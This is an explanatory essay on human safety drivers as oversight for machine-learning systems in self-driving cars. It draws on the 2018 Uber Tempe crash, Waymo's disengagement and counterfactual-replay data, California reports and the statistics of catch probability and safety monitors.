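# Human Oversight as a Safety Backup: Does It Build Confidence in Machine Learning When Incidents Are Rare?

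## What is a human backup, and what is it supposed to prove?

A human backup is a person who watches an automated system while it does real work and can stop or correct it when it goes wrong. Developers of self-driving cars have long relied on human backups and still do. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes injuries that sudden braking caused among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, two American robotaxi companies. A human backup suits any organisation that wants to use a machine learning system (software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote) before anyone knows how often it will fail. The person's main job is to prevent harm. The record of their interventions also serves as evidence about the system, but the value of that evidence is less obvious, especially once serious failures have become rare.

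### One failure and its three possible outcomes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as its *human monitor*, a person who watches an automated system and can stop or correct it. In a test car, this person is usually called the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline in tenths of a second.

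Radar detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change the software discarded the positions it had recorded for her, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not register a coming collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second because its designers wanted to avoid violent braking at false alarms and relied on the safety driver to take over if the danger was real. No warning sounded at the start of that second.

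This was a *hazardous failure*, meaning system behaviour that would cause an incident if nobody intervened. An *incident* is harm or a serious breach that actually occurs. Whether this failure became an incident depended on the safety driver.

She could have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and that the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. If she had braked in time, a tablet on the dashboard would have shown two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the car. Uber instructed drivers to press one of them and report the event to a supervisor afterwards. An intervention that stops a hazardous failure before it becomes an incident is a *catch*. Nobody gets hurt, and the developer still learns of a defect.

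She missed it, and the incident was visible to everyone. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The pedestrian died. A death of this kind also produces a great deal of evidence, since investigators analyze the car's data and the developer has to answer for what they find.

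The third possibility leaves no documents, so this example is partly hypothetical. The safety driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes earlier. At the speed limit, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. Suppose the car had passed a cyclist so closely during those seconds that he swerved into the kerb and broke his wrist. The car doesn't touch him, no alarm sounds, the driver doesn't take over, and the cyclist never finds out whose car it was. The onboard cameras might have recorded part of it, but someone would have had to check the footage, and Uber's supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos of their drivers. In the test log, that lap would look the same as a faultless one. The incident would be a *silent failure*, meaning a hazardous failure that the monitor misses and whose consequences nobody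 notices during the observation period.

Three quantities let us count such events. *Exposure*, written N, is the amount of operation observed, measured in miles for a car and in hours, decisions or tasks for other systems. The *failure rate*, written λ (lambda), is the number of hazardous failures per unit of exposure. The *catch probability*, written c, is the share of hazardous failures that the human monitor stops in time. If a fleet produces ten hazardous failures in a million miles and its safety drivers stop nine of them, the failure rate is ten per million miles and the catch probability is 0.9. The tenth failure becomes either a visible incident or a silent failure.

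Exposure is the only one of these quantities that an assessor can measure directly. The true number of hazardous failures includes those that nobody saw, and the catch probability is a share of that total, so it also depends on the unseen failures.

### Two jobs for one person

Uber's procedures required its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. They also had to notice unusual events, on the road or in the car's behaviour, and log them on the tablet. The drivers' job was thus both to limit harm and to help measure how the system performed.

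These are different kinds of work, and until about five months before the crash Uber had given them to different people: one employee watched the road while a colleague in the same car took notes. The company then installed the tablet, which simplified the note-taking, and withdrew the second employee. The NTSB found fault with this decision on two grounds. A driver alone had to look away from the road, even if seldom, in order to operate the tablet, and the car had lost a second pair of eyes that might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of her duties. (The driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's own data contradict her.)

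Preventing harm and measuring the system's performance also conflict in a way that extra staff would not fix. A safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble protects the public well, but leaves open whether the car would have coped. Most takeovers are poor evidence of danger. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Waymo's own staff, examined the company's disengagements, which are switches from automated to human control, and found by simulation that fewer than one in a thousand would have ended in any contact had the car carried on. Waiting each time to see what the car would do next would give far better measurements, but no developer could defend the risk to other road users. Preventing harm therefore takes precedence, and developers have to measure performance from events that the human monitor cut short.

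Some human backups must approve each action before it takes effect, while others, like a safety driver, only watch and can intervene. If a bank clerk must release every payment that a program proposes, no money moves until the clerk acts. But a ship under automatic steering keeps moving if the officer on the bridge does nothing. The NTSB lists the grounding of a passenger ship among its cases of people who monitored automation too little.

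Payments stop if the clerk leaves the desk, but the ship sails on if the officer's mind wanders. The arrangements also differ in what the organisation can learn from them. The clerk records a yes or no for every payment, although a yes clicked without reading looks the same as a considered one. The officer produces data only by stepping in, so a watch with no interventions may mean that the officer checked the course and found it right, or that the officer never checked it. Safety drivers are in the officer's position, and their logs are ambiguous in the same way.

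### Safe with a monitor, and safe alone

When a company reports millions of miles of testing without a serious crash, it is easy to confuse the claim that the car and its safety driver together are safe enough to be on the road with the claim that the car would be safe with nobody watching it. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the supervisor and the test car as one system. The rate of failures visible from outside that system then depends on how often the automation fails, multiplied by the share of those failures that the supervisor does not handle.

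Two hypothetical cars show why the distinction matters. The first has a hazardous failure every 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 99 out of 100. The second has one every 10,000 miles, and its driver catches 9 out of 10. In both cases, one failure gets past the driver every 100,000 miles on average, so the cars' incident records will look alike if every missed failure is recorded. Without the drivers, the first car would be ten times as dangerous as the second. To tell the cars apart, an assessor needs to know about the failures the drivers caught as well as those they missed, and needs some independent evidence of how good the drivers are.

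Waymo's figures show a gap of this kind. Schwall and colleagues report on 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. Over that distance the cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, several of them very minor. Waymo's engineers then simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29. By the company's own count, then, well under half of the contacts relevant to how the automation performs by itself actually happened. Schwall and colleagues do not expect any of the 47 to have caused severe or life-threatening injuries. They describe such simulations as informative but not definitive, and acknowledge that an event may turn out differently with an operator on board than without one.

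Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* writes this distinction into law. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. To satisfy the self-driving test, a vehicle must be capable of travelling this way safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its makers intend it for. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that a vehicle does not count as capable of autonomous travel if it needs a person to watch it and intervene to keep it safe or lawful. A good record with safety drivers may well support an application under such a test, but it cannot be enough to show that the vehicle passes, because the test concerns travel without a safety driver.

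### Why machine learning depends on operating evidence

Engineers have other ways of gaining confidence in software, and they rely heavily on these for conventional programs. A team writes a specification, which states what the program must do in each situation, and then checks the code against it through review, testing and sometimes mathematical proof. Western aviation regulators also rely heavily on this approach. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that, for design faults in software, regulators ask developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, but not to show statistically that catastrophic failures are as rare as the rules require.

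A machine learning component offers much less to check. Its developers assemble examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the component's outputs fit them. Nobody has a complete written specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is largely why developers use examples. An engineer also cannot work out from the numbers how the component will label a woman with a bicycle on a dark road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that machine learning rules out most established methods for gaining assurance and so makes evidence from operation more important than for older systems. Bishop and colleagues reach the same view of self-driving cars, arguing that the case for their safety has to rest on test driving, first in simulation and then in real traffic.

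The point has limits. A self-driving car also contains simpler parts, such as a subsystem for stopping safely, and Zhao and colleagues note that designers may be able to build these without machine learning and verify them in the traditional way. Inspection could arguably have revealed part of what went wrong in Tempe, too. A reviewer with the design documents could have seen that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, and that it didn't account for people crossing in the middle of a block. But engineers mostly find out by running the system how often the label would change for a particular person, at night and at that distance.

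The main argument for a human backup is that it lets the developer collect more evidence from real operation at a tolerable risk. Real operation is dangerous while the system is unproven, but a person can stop most failures in time. Each failure the person catches exposes a defect without harming anyone. After a long period with few catches and no incidents, the developer has a reason to extend the operation and, eventually, to ask whether the person is still necessary.

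The central difficulty is that a record with few incidents becomes harder to interpret as the system improves. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven the same 11-mile loop about 50,000 times. The company's records for the preceding year and a half listed 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had run into the test car, in two a passer-by had vandalised it, and in the other two it had struck a bent bollard and a parked car. An outsider with that list would have had little reason to expect a pedestrian's death. The list leaves out the catches, where the human backup stepped in to prevent an incident. These might have given more warning, but they also become rarer as a system improves. A car that is safe enough and one that is several times too dangerous may both drive for months without incident. Bishop and colleagues make the general point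 that a system can fall short of a strict enough safety requirement and still pass any amount of testing a developer could afford.

The human monitor may also change over the same period. According to research that the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A log with very few interventions could therefore reflect a better car, a less attentive driver, or both.

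## Why can supervised operation produce safety evidence at an acceptable risk?

If a safety driver stays equally attentive however often the car fails, the driver catches a constant fraction c of its hazardous failures. Over N miles, a system with failure rate λ per mile produces about λN such failures. The driver catches cλN of them, and the remaining (1−c)λN become incidents, whether or not anyone notices.

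A developer willing to accept H incidents during a test programme can test the car for about H/λ miles without a driver, or about H/(λ(1−c)) miles with one, which is 1/(1−c) times as far. A driver who catches nine failures in ten allows ten times as much driving for the same number of incidents, and one who catches 98 in 100 allows fifty times as much.

### A million supervised miles

Suppose a car has one hazardous failure every 10,000 miles, and its driver catches each failure with probability 0.98. In a million miles, the car fails about 100 times. The driver catches about 98 failures, and the other two become incidents. Without a driver, the same million miles would cause about 100 incidents. A developer who would tolerate only two incidents would have to stop testing the unsupervised car after about 20,000 miles, having seen two failures rather than 100.

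Two failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. When rare events happen independently, their number varies by chance, and the standard error (the typical size of that variation) is roughly the square root of the number expected. For 100 failures the standard error is 10, so the developer learns the failure rate to within about 10%. For two failures it is 1.4, or about 70%. The human backup therefore makes the estimate about seven times as precise for the same amount of harm.

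This precision depends on failures being independent and the failure rate being constant. Zhao and colleagues assume both in their model, but accept that neither may strictly hold. The model best fits a finished version of a car in unchanging conditions, whereas developers normally update their cars while testing them. Failures can also be related. If 40 of the 100 failures happened at one badly mapped junction that the car passes every morning, the developer has learned a lot about that junction but less about everywhere else, and a 10% margin is too narrow.

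A single failure rate also combines different kinds of event. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 real and simulated contacts around Phoenix. Fifteen were angled collisions, mostly with vehicles that had failed to give way, and 14 of these were simulated. Another 16 were rear-end contacts, of which 14 were real. An operator can brake for a car that cuts across the road, but can do little about someone who runs into the back of a stationary vehicle. Few of these rear-end contacts would count as hazardous failures of Waymo's system, since the other driver was usually to blame. Events also differ in severity. Waymo's staff consider 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate or large changes in the frequency of minor contacts, but not enough for meaningful conclusions about severe ones. Similarly, if operators catch a hundred failures and most are mild, the resulting rate mainly describes mild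 failures.

### Why the catches carry the evidence

In the example, the developer has recorded 98 catches and two incidents. Either number could be used to estimate the failure rate, but both estimates depend on the probability that the driver catches a failure, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose that probability is between 0.90 and 0.99. The 98 catches then imply a total of between 99 and 109 failures, while the two incidents imply between 20 and 200. Misjudging the driver therefore changes an estimate based on catches far less than one based on incidents. However, catches are harder to count reliably, because it is often unclear whether an intervention really stopped a hazardous failure.

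A record with no incidents is even harder to interpret. The car in the example has roughly a one in seven chance of finishing its million miles without an incident, and its developer might then be tempted to announce a perfect safety record. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three* for such cases. After N independent trials without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/N. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events would be at most 5%. A million miles without an incident therefore give an upper bound of about three incidents per million miles.

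But that bound applies to λ(1−c), the rate of failures that get past the driver. To bound λ alone, the assessor has to divide by 1−c. With a catch probability of 0.98, a bound of three incidents per million miles becomes a bound of 150 hazardous failures per million miles, or one every 6,700 miles. The clean record is thus compatible with a car even worse than the one in the example.

| Catch probability (c) | Exposure allowed for the same harm | Highest failure rate compatible with a million clean miles |
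|---|---|---|
| 0 (no driver) | 1× | one per 333,000 miles |
| 0.90 | 10× | one per 33,000 miles |
| 0.98 | 50× | one per 6,700 miles |
| 0.99 | 100× | one per 3,300 miles |

A better safety driver lets a developer do more test driving at an acceptable risk, but also makes a clean record weaker evidence about the car. If a developer publishes only the harm record of a well-supervised fleet, that record is mostly evidence about the drivers.

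Early claims about self-driving cars had this problem. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation by Smith that a car would need to drive 725,000 miles without incident or human assistance before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. By April 2013 Google's cars had driven more than 435,000 miles with one crash, which the company attributed to the person driving at the time. But people close to the project said a car could travel 50,000 miles on freeways without an intervention. At that rate, a car would need help about 14 times before reaching 725,000 miles.

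Data from San Francisco support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per million miles in the city, excluding freeways. Supervised test cars crashed about as often as Uber's human drivers. With nobody inside to take over, Waymo's cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The supervised figure pools several companies, and Chen and Shladover consider all the samples too small to show whether the automation is safer than human drivers. Still, nobody could have predicted from the supervised figure that the two companies would fall on opposite sides of the human rate.

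### What a developer gains besides a number

A developer could also collect failures in a simulator, where they harm nobody, but a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. One of Google's test cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom, and Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that no plausible simulation would have included her. Engineers can add such a scene once a car has encountered it, so real driving improves the simulator.

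Each catch also leaves a recording that engineers can examine for a cause. Schwall and colleagues report that when the simulation of a disengagement shows room for improvement, Waymo's engineers use it to develop and test a change to the software. They also add the event to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. Four times in the Phoenix data, a Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on when a driver behind tried to squeeze past on the right. The operator took over each time, and in the simulations the car turned into the other vehicle's path. These events suggest a specific weakness that engineers can work on and that a crash rate would not reveal.

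Some lessons are about how other people react to the car. In three of the 47 contacts, one real and two simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into the side of a Waymo car that had just stopped. Waymo's staff suspect that the car had slowed in a way the other person did not expect. A simulated pedestrian would have reacted this way only if a programmer already knew what surprises real pedestrians.

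A correction can also serve as training data. Like an incident, it shows that the system did something wrong, but it also shows what a competent person did instead, from the same position and at the same speed. Such examples are hard to get in any other way. Good drivers seldom drift towards a kerb, so a system trained only on recordings of their driving learns little about what to do once it starts to drift. Corrections provide these examples because they happen in the situations that the system's own mistakes create.

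Researchers have studied training with a human partner in simulators, where mistakes do little harm. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes experiments on simulated roads scattered with moving vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. The researchers counted collisions both during and after training, and tested the trained systems on roads kept separate from the training set. Collisions during training matter because a method that needs thousands of crashes to produce a safe driver would be useless on a real street. The researchers also treat the human partner's safety and mental effort as practical limits on training in real vehicles. The quality of the corrections depends on the partner too, since a nervous safety driver who brakes unnecessarily may teach the car to do the same.

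Using catches for improvement also conflicts with using them for measurement. Once engineers have retrained the software on 98 catches, those catches are evidence about the old version. Running the new version through the same 98 situations is not a fair test, because it has already learned from them. For this reason, Waymo's staff ran their simulations with the software each car had been using at the time, and warned that results from the newest version could mislead. The new version may well be safer, but Zhao and colleagues point out that some updates make a system less reliable. To find out whether the new version is safer, a developer has to collect new failures on the road.

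### Risk to people who did not agree to it

The two incidents in the example may involve people who have never heard of the test, such as a passing cyclist. Goedicke and colleagues argue that companies testing on public roads are in effect experimenting on everyone their cars meet. They judge this practice by the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. They use it as a source of moral norms, since the federal rules based on it do not directly cover most of these tests. Under its principles, researchers should distribute burdens and benefits fairly and obtain informed consent, which a passenger can give before getting in but a pedestrian cannot. In a road test, the people nearby bear the risk, while the company gets most of the new knowledge. Residents of San Francisco have made the same complaint, and *Understanding and addressing the resistance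 towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes one who objected to being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing".

Public testing is usually compared with medicine. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, note that even during the COVID-19 pandemic people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine before testing its safety. They want developers to inform the people they put at risk, report harmful events, and leave existing safeguards in place. Uber violated the last principle by disabling the factory-fitted emergency braking on the Volvo involved in the fatal Tempe test crash, by its own account to reduce erratic behaviour. The driver did not catch the failure, and the then chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought the braking system could possibly have prevented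 the death.

People usually reply by accepting that bystanders are at risk and asking how large the risk is. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay written after an accident involving a Tesla, makes this argument by comparing test cars with teenage learners, whom we also allow on the road with an adult beside them. In the model, a supervised car causes λ(1−c) incidents per mile. If ordinary drivers cause comparable incidents at a rate h, the test car is no more dangerous per mile than an ordinary one as long as λ(1−c) ≤ h, or equivalently c ≥ 1 − h/λ. If h is one incident per 500,000 miles, the car in the example, which fails every 10,000 miles, just meets this condition with a catch probability of 0.98. A cruder prototype that fails every 1,000 miles would need a driver who misses no more than one failure in 500, and should be kept on a closed track if no driver is that reliable.

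The supervised cars in Chen and Shladover's data crashed about as often as Uber's human drivers, which is some evidence that developers can meet this standard. Critics sometimes point to the number of people killed. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who says a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. A count of deaths cannot show whether developers meet the standard unless it is compared with the number of deaths that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The comparison with a drug trial is stronger as a point about consent, because patients in a trial have normally agreed to take part.

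Bounding the risk is also difficult in practice, because a developer needs estimates of λ and c before the first mile on a public road, when it has no operating record. The estimates have to come from simulation, closed tracks and tests of the drivers. Koopman and Osyk would require a developer to argue in advance that its supervisors are alert, can respond in time and handle failures adequately, and that the car fails in ways people can effectively supervise. The last condition matters because catch probability can rise or fall as a car improves.

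Even a correct estimate of the average risk doesn't show who bears it. A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving called for a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated cars should be no more dangerous than human drivers. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that this is not enough, since a fleet could lower the total harm and still shift some of it onto vulnerable groups. For example, a test car might meet the standard on average because it protected people in other vehicles well, even if it was worse than a human driver at noticing wheelchair users.

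The comparison with ordinary driving therefore addresses the objection about the amount of risk, but not the one about consent. Goedicke and colleagues look to emergency medicine, where researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient for permission. American rules allow such research if an ethics board approves it and the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish their results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think that public authorities could similarly approve road tests on a community's behalf, provided that companies share their data, including detailed records of disengagements and near-crashes. This seems a reasonable substitute for individual consent, and the data-sharing condition is well chosen because crash reports alone omit the crashes that supervising drivers prevented.

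## What do human interventions reveal about the system?

Records of disengagements help outsiders only if someone can tell which ones prevented a collision. After taking over, Uber's safety drivers noted on a tablet whether they thought the situation was hazardous, but their entries don't show whether the car would have hit anything.

Drivers take over for many reasons besides danger. Zhao and colleagues give the examples of a driver who doubts the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern and one who finds the ride uncomfortable. A driver may also think the car is driving too cautiously. Schwall and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator who sees the car slowing for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, realises the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, and takes over to keep up speed. These are all *false interventions*, meaning that they don't prevent a hazardous failure.

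Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times in a million miles, and 98 of these are catches while the rest are false interventions. A developer who counts every takeover as a hazardous failure will overestimate the failure rate about tenfold. This errs on the side of caution, but it makes later changes hard to interpret. If the drivers relax and make half as many false interventions, the apparent failure rate falls by 45%, even though the car hasn't changed.

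### What California's reports recorded

California has collected crash and disengagement reports from companies testing on its public roads since 2014. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews the research based on these reports and distinguishes three types of disengagement. The car starts the handover in an automated disengagement, and the driver starts it in a manual one. In a planned disengagement, engineers deliberately introduce a fault as part of a test.

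Only manual disengagements, which the driver starts, can be cases of a human catching a problem the car missed. When the car detects a fault and hands over control, the outcome without a driver would have depended on whether the car could stop safely by itself. However, before 2018 some companies did not clearly report who started each disengagement. Banerjee and colleagues found that operators started about half of the disengagements in a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016. Boggs and colleagues found that operators started a quarter in a later sample covering more companies.

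The reports for 2016 show how hard it is to compare companies. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements. Waymo drove 635,868 miles, over 95% of the total, and reported 124 disengagements, or one every 5,100 miles. The other eight companies reported 2,454 in fewer than 33,500 miles, which is at least one every 14 miles. Waymo's cars may well have been better, but these figures don't establish that they were hundreds of times safer. In a guide to safety arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that the public data do not record the types of road. A company that tests on motorways will probably have fewer disengagements than one that tests in crowded city streets, and a company trying out a new component will tend to have more than one running a finished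 system.

The stated causes are not much more informative. California did not prescribe categories, so each research team devised its own. Boggs and colleagues attributed 89% of disengagements to problems in the system, including 35% to planning and 21% to perception. But a car may plan a bad route because its sensors supplied bad data, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody can trace the fault that far from the public reports. The company might be able to trace it using its own logs.

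Crash reports can also make disengagements look more dangerous than they are. Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself beforehand. A disengagement occurred in 24% of them, and 68% of those disengagements led straight to the collision. But these percentages cover only trips that ended in a crash. Earlier studies found that between 0.5% and 0.8% of all reported disengagements led to one. The rest may still have been necessary, because a takeover is meant to prevent a crash.

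### How the rate can move while the car stays the same

Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety. False interventions inflate it, and it omits silent failures. An assessor can't rely on the trend either, because the driver's ability to supervise changes as the car develops, which changes the size of these errors. Zhao and colleagues also warn that using the rate to measure safety gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of safety.

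A company can lower its disengagement rate without improving the car by changing one instruction to its safety drivers. Suppose a car has 100 hazardous failures in a million miles, and its developer tells the drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They take over 2,000 times and catch 99 failures. The developer then tells them to wait longer before taking over. Over the same distance, with the same number of failures, they take over 200 times and catch 90. The disengagement rate has fallen by 90%, and the number of incidents has risen from one to ten. In the model with λ and c, the failure rate is unchanged and only the catch probability has dropped, but a reader of the annual disengagement figures would think the car had improved enormously.

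The disengagement rate can fall without anyone acting in bad faith. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that drivers may come to trust a car and that engineers may change the threshold at which it hands over control. Some manufacturers also exclude manual disengagements that they consider unnecessary. This is defensible in principle because it removes false interventions from the count. But each company decides for itself which takeovers were unnecessary, and an outsider who sees only the remaining ones cannot check that decision.

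These explanations all apply to the most encouraging trend in the California data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the lowest rate of any manufacturer fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Better software probably accounts for some of that drop, but the published figures can't show how much.

Zhao and colleagues do see uses for such trends. They had previously fitted statistical models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, and found that the models forecast further disengagements well. A developer can use these forecasts to plan a test programme, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether the current version is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend and the forecast won't reflect this until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues also accept that many disengagements are near misses from which engineers can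 learn, and that better monitoring and log analysis might remove enough errors from the data to make it useful in a safety argument.

### Replaying a takeover

*Counterfactual replay* uses recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the human intervention. It is the main way to separate catches from false interventions. Schwall and colleagues published a detailed account of Waymo's method in 2020, and their example of an operator who overrides an overly cautious car shows why the method takes several steps.

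The engineers first cut off the record at the moment the operator takes over. They keep the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with its sensor data. Everything up to that point really happened, so a replay is more realistic than a scenario invented by a programmer.

They then let the driving software continue from there and calculate the path the car would have taken. In the example, the car slows considerably for the pedestrian before going on. They compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else nearby. If the car is never in the same place as another road user at the same time, they record no contact.

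In this case, the paths overlap. The operator had resumed speed, so the driver following the Waymo car did not slow down. In the simulation, the Waymo car brakes, but the car behind it continues as recorded and drives through the Waymo car's position. This is unrealistic because a real driver would have seen the Waymo car slowing and would probably have braked.

So whenever paths overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how they would react. The model includes a delay before the person responds and limits on how hard they can brake or swerve. Waymo uses separate models for different road users, such as lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and calibrates them with data on real collisions and near-collisions. If the simulated driver behind stops in time, the operator's takeover was a false intervention.

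If the simulation still ends in contact, the engineers use national crash data to estimate its severity from what the car hits and the speed and angle of impact. The replay covers only a few seconds after the takeover, because predicting people's behaviour becomes much harder over longer periods.

The 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts from Phoenix divide as follows by expected severity.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
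|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of some injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |

About half of the harmless contacts were simulated, compared with 13 of the 17 more serious ones. If the replays are roughly accurate, the operators were especially useful where injury was possible, and a list of only the actual contacts would have understated both the number and the severity of the contacts the automation would have had without them.

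Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality. The operator took over but didn't prevent the contact, and the replay showed that it would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Waymo counted both according to the worse outcome. A model in which the operator either catches a failure or misses it doesn't describe these cases well, because the operator only reduced the harm.

Fault is another complication, because Waymo's staff attribute nearly all the contacts at least partly to other people's errors. In one replay, a tractor-trailer fails to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo car brakes from 44 to 31 mph but still hits it. The truck driver broke the law, but the operator in the real car avoided the collision. This is relevant evidence for an assessor who wants to know whether the car can do without an operator, regardless of who was to blame.

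### How far to trust a replay

The result of a replay can depend on a single assumption about how a person would behave. Late one night, a Waymo car met a vehicle coming towards it in its own lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, which is reasonable given how the person was driving. If they had assumed a more alert driver, the same takeover might have counted as a false intervention.

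Waymo's models also gave a single response to each situation, although real people vary in how fast they react. Waymo's staff chose this for simplicity and transparency, and note that other methods can calculate the probability of contact. If ten takeovers each had a 30% chance of ending in contact had the car carried on, the expected number of contacts would be three, but a model of a typical driver might predict none. It could also predict too many if the typical driver reacts just too late.

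Waymo owns the behaviour models and used them to judge its own cars. This doesn't justify rejecting the results, which included 29 contacts that nobody outside Waymo would otherwise have known about. But an independent assessor would want to rerun the replays with different reaction times and see how many verdicts changed. Replay also starts from a takeover, so it can't find failures where the operator didn't take over.

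Engineers still use the basic idea. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites Waymo's method as a precedent for judging the interventions of an automatic safety monitor. The same problem arises there, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

### Where "one in five" comes from

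Waymo's Phoenix study found simulated contact in fewer than one disengagement in a thousand. Bloomfield and colleagues give a much higher estimate, stating that about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver. They attribute this figure to simulations by Google and Waymo, the developer of the cars, so it is not independent. They do not give the year or the number of disengagements it is based on.

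The figures differ mainly because they define disengagement differently. Schwall and colleagues count every time the automated mode is switched off, for any reason, while California's definition covers only certain safety-relevant cases. If the 27 takeovers that prevented a contact were less than 0.1% of the Phoenix total, that total was more than 27,000, or at least one disengagement every 230 miles. The best rate in California that year was one every 13,000 miles. If a company discards most harmless takeovers before counting, a larger share of those left will have prevented a contact.

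Comparing prevented collisions per mile avoids this problem. If operators started about half of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016, and one in five of those would have ended in a collision, they prevented about 12 collisions, or roughly 20 per million miles. The Phoenix replays give just under five simulated contacts per million miles. The comparison is rough because the one-in-five estimate may come from other years' data and the two fleets drove in different places. Still, these rates differ by a factor of about four, while the shares of all takeovers differed by a factor of more than 200. Three years of development and easier streets could plausibly explain the smaller gap. Anyone applying the one-in-five estimate to another log of takeovers should therefore first check what that log leaves out.

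### Why false alarms and missed hazards need separate counts

A monitor can err by intervening when there is no hazard or by failing to intervene when there is one. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor knows how many errors a monitor has made but not which kind. Their monitor is software that checks the driving program's proposals and either allows them or intervenes, but a safety driver faces the same choice.

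An invented log illustrates the ideal record. Each entry contains the car's speed, its distance from the nearest relevant object, how quickly the gap is closing, the monitor's decision and the correct decision. A rule fixed in advance determines the correct decision without using the monitor's own score. If the monitor allowed the proposal and nothing later altered the car's course, the later recording shows whether that was right. If it intervened, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. In 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, the invented monitor makes two false alarms, misses two hazards and is right 49,996 times.

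A less detailed log would contain only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such a log can be far too optimistic, even when the assessor uses *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), a method designed to be cautious. CBI fixes only the prior beliefs that the assessor can defend and gives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one mistake in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a somewhat looser limit. The type of log makes no difference as long as the monitor makes no mistakes. If the monitor makes one mistake, it must then complete a further run of faultless decisions before the assessor can be 95% confident again, and the length of that run depends on the type of log.

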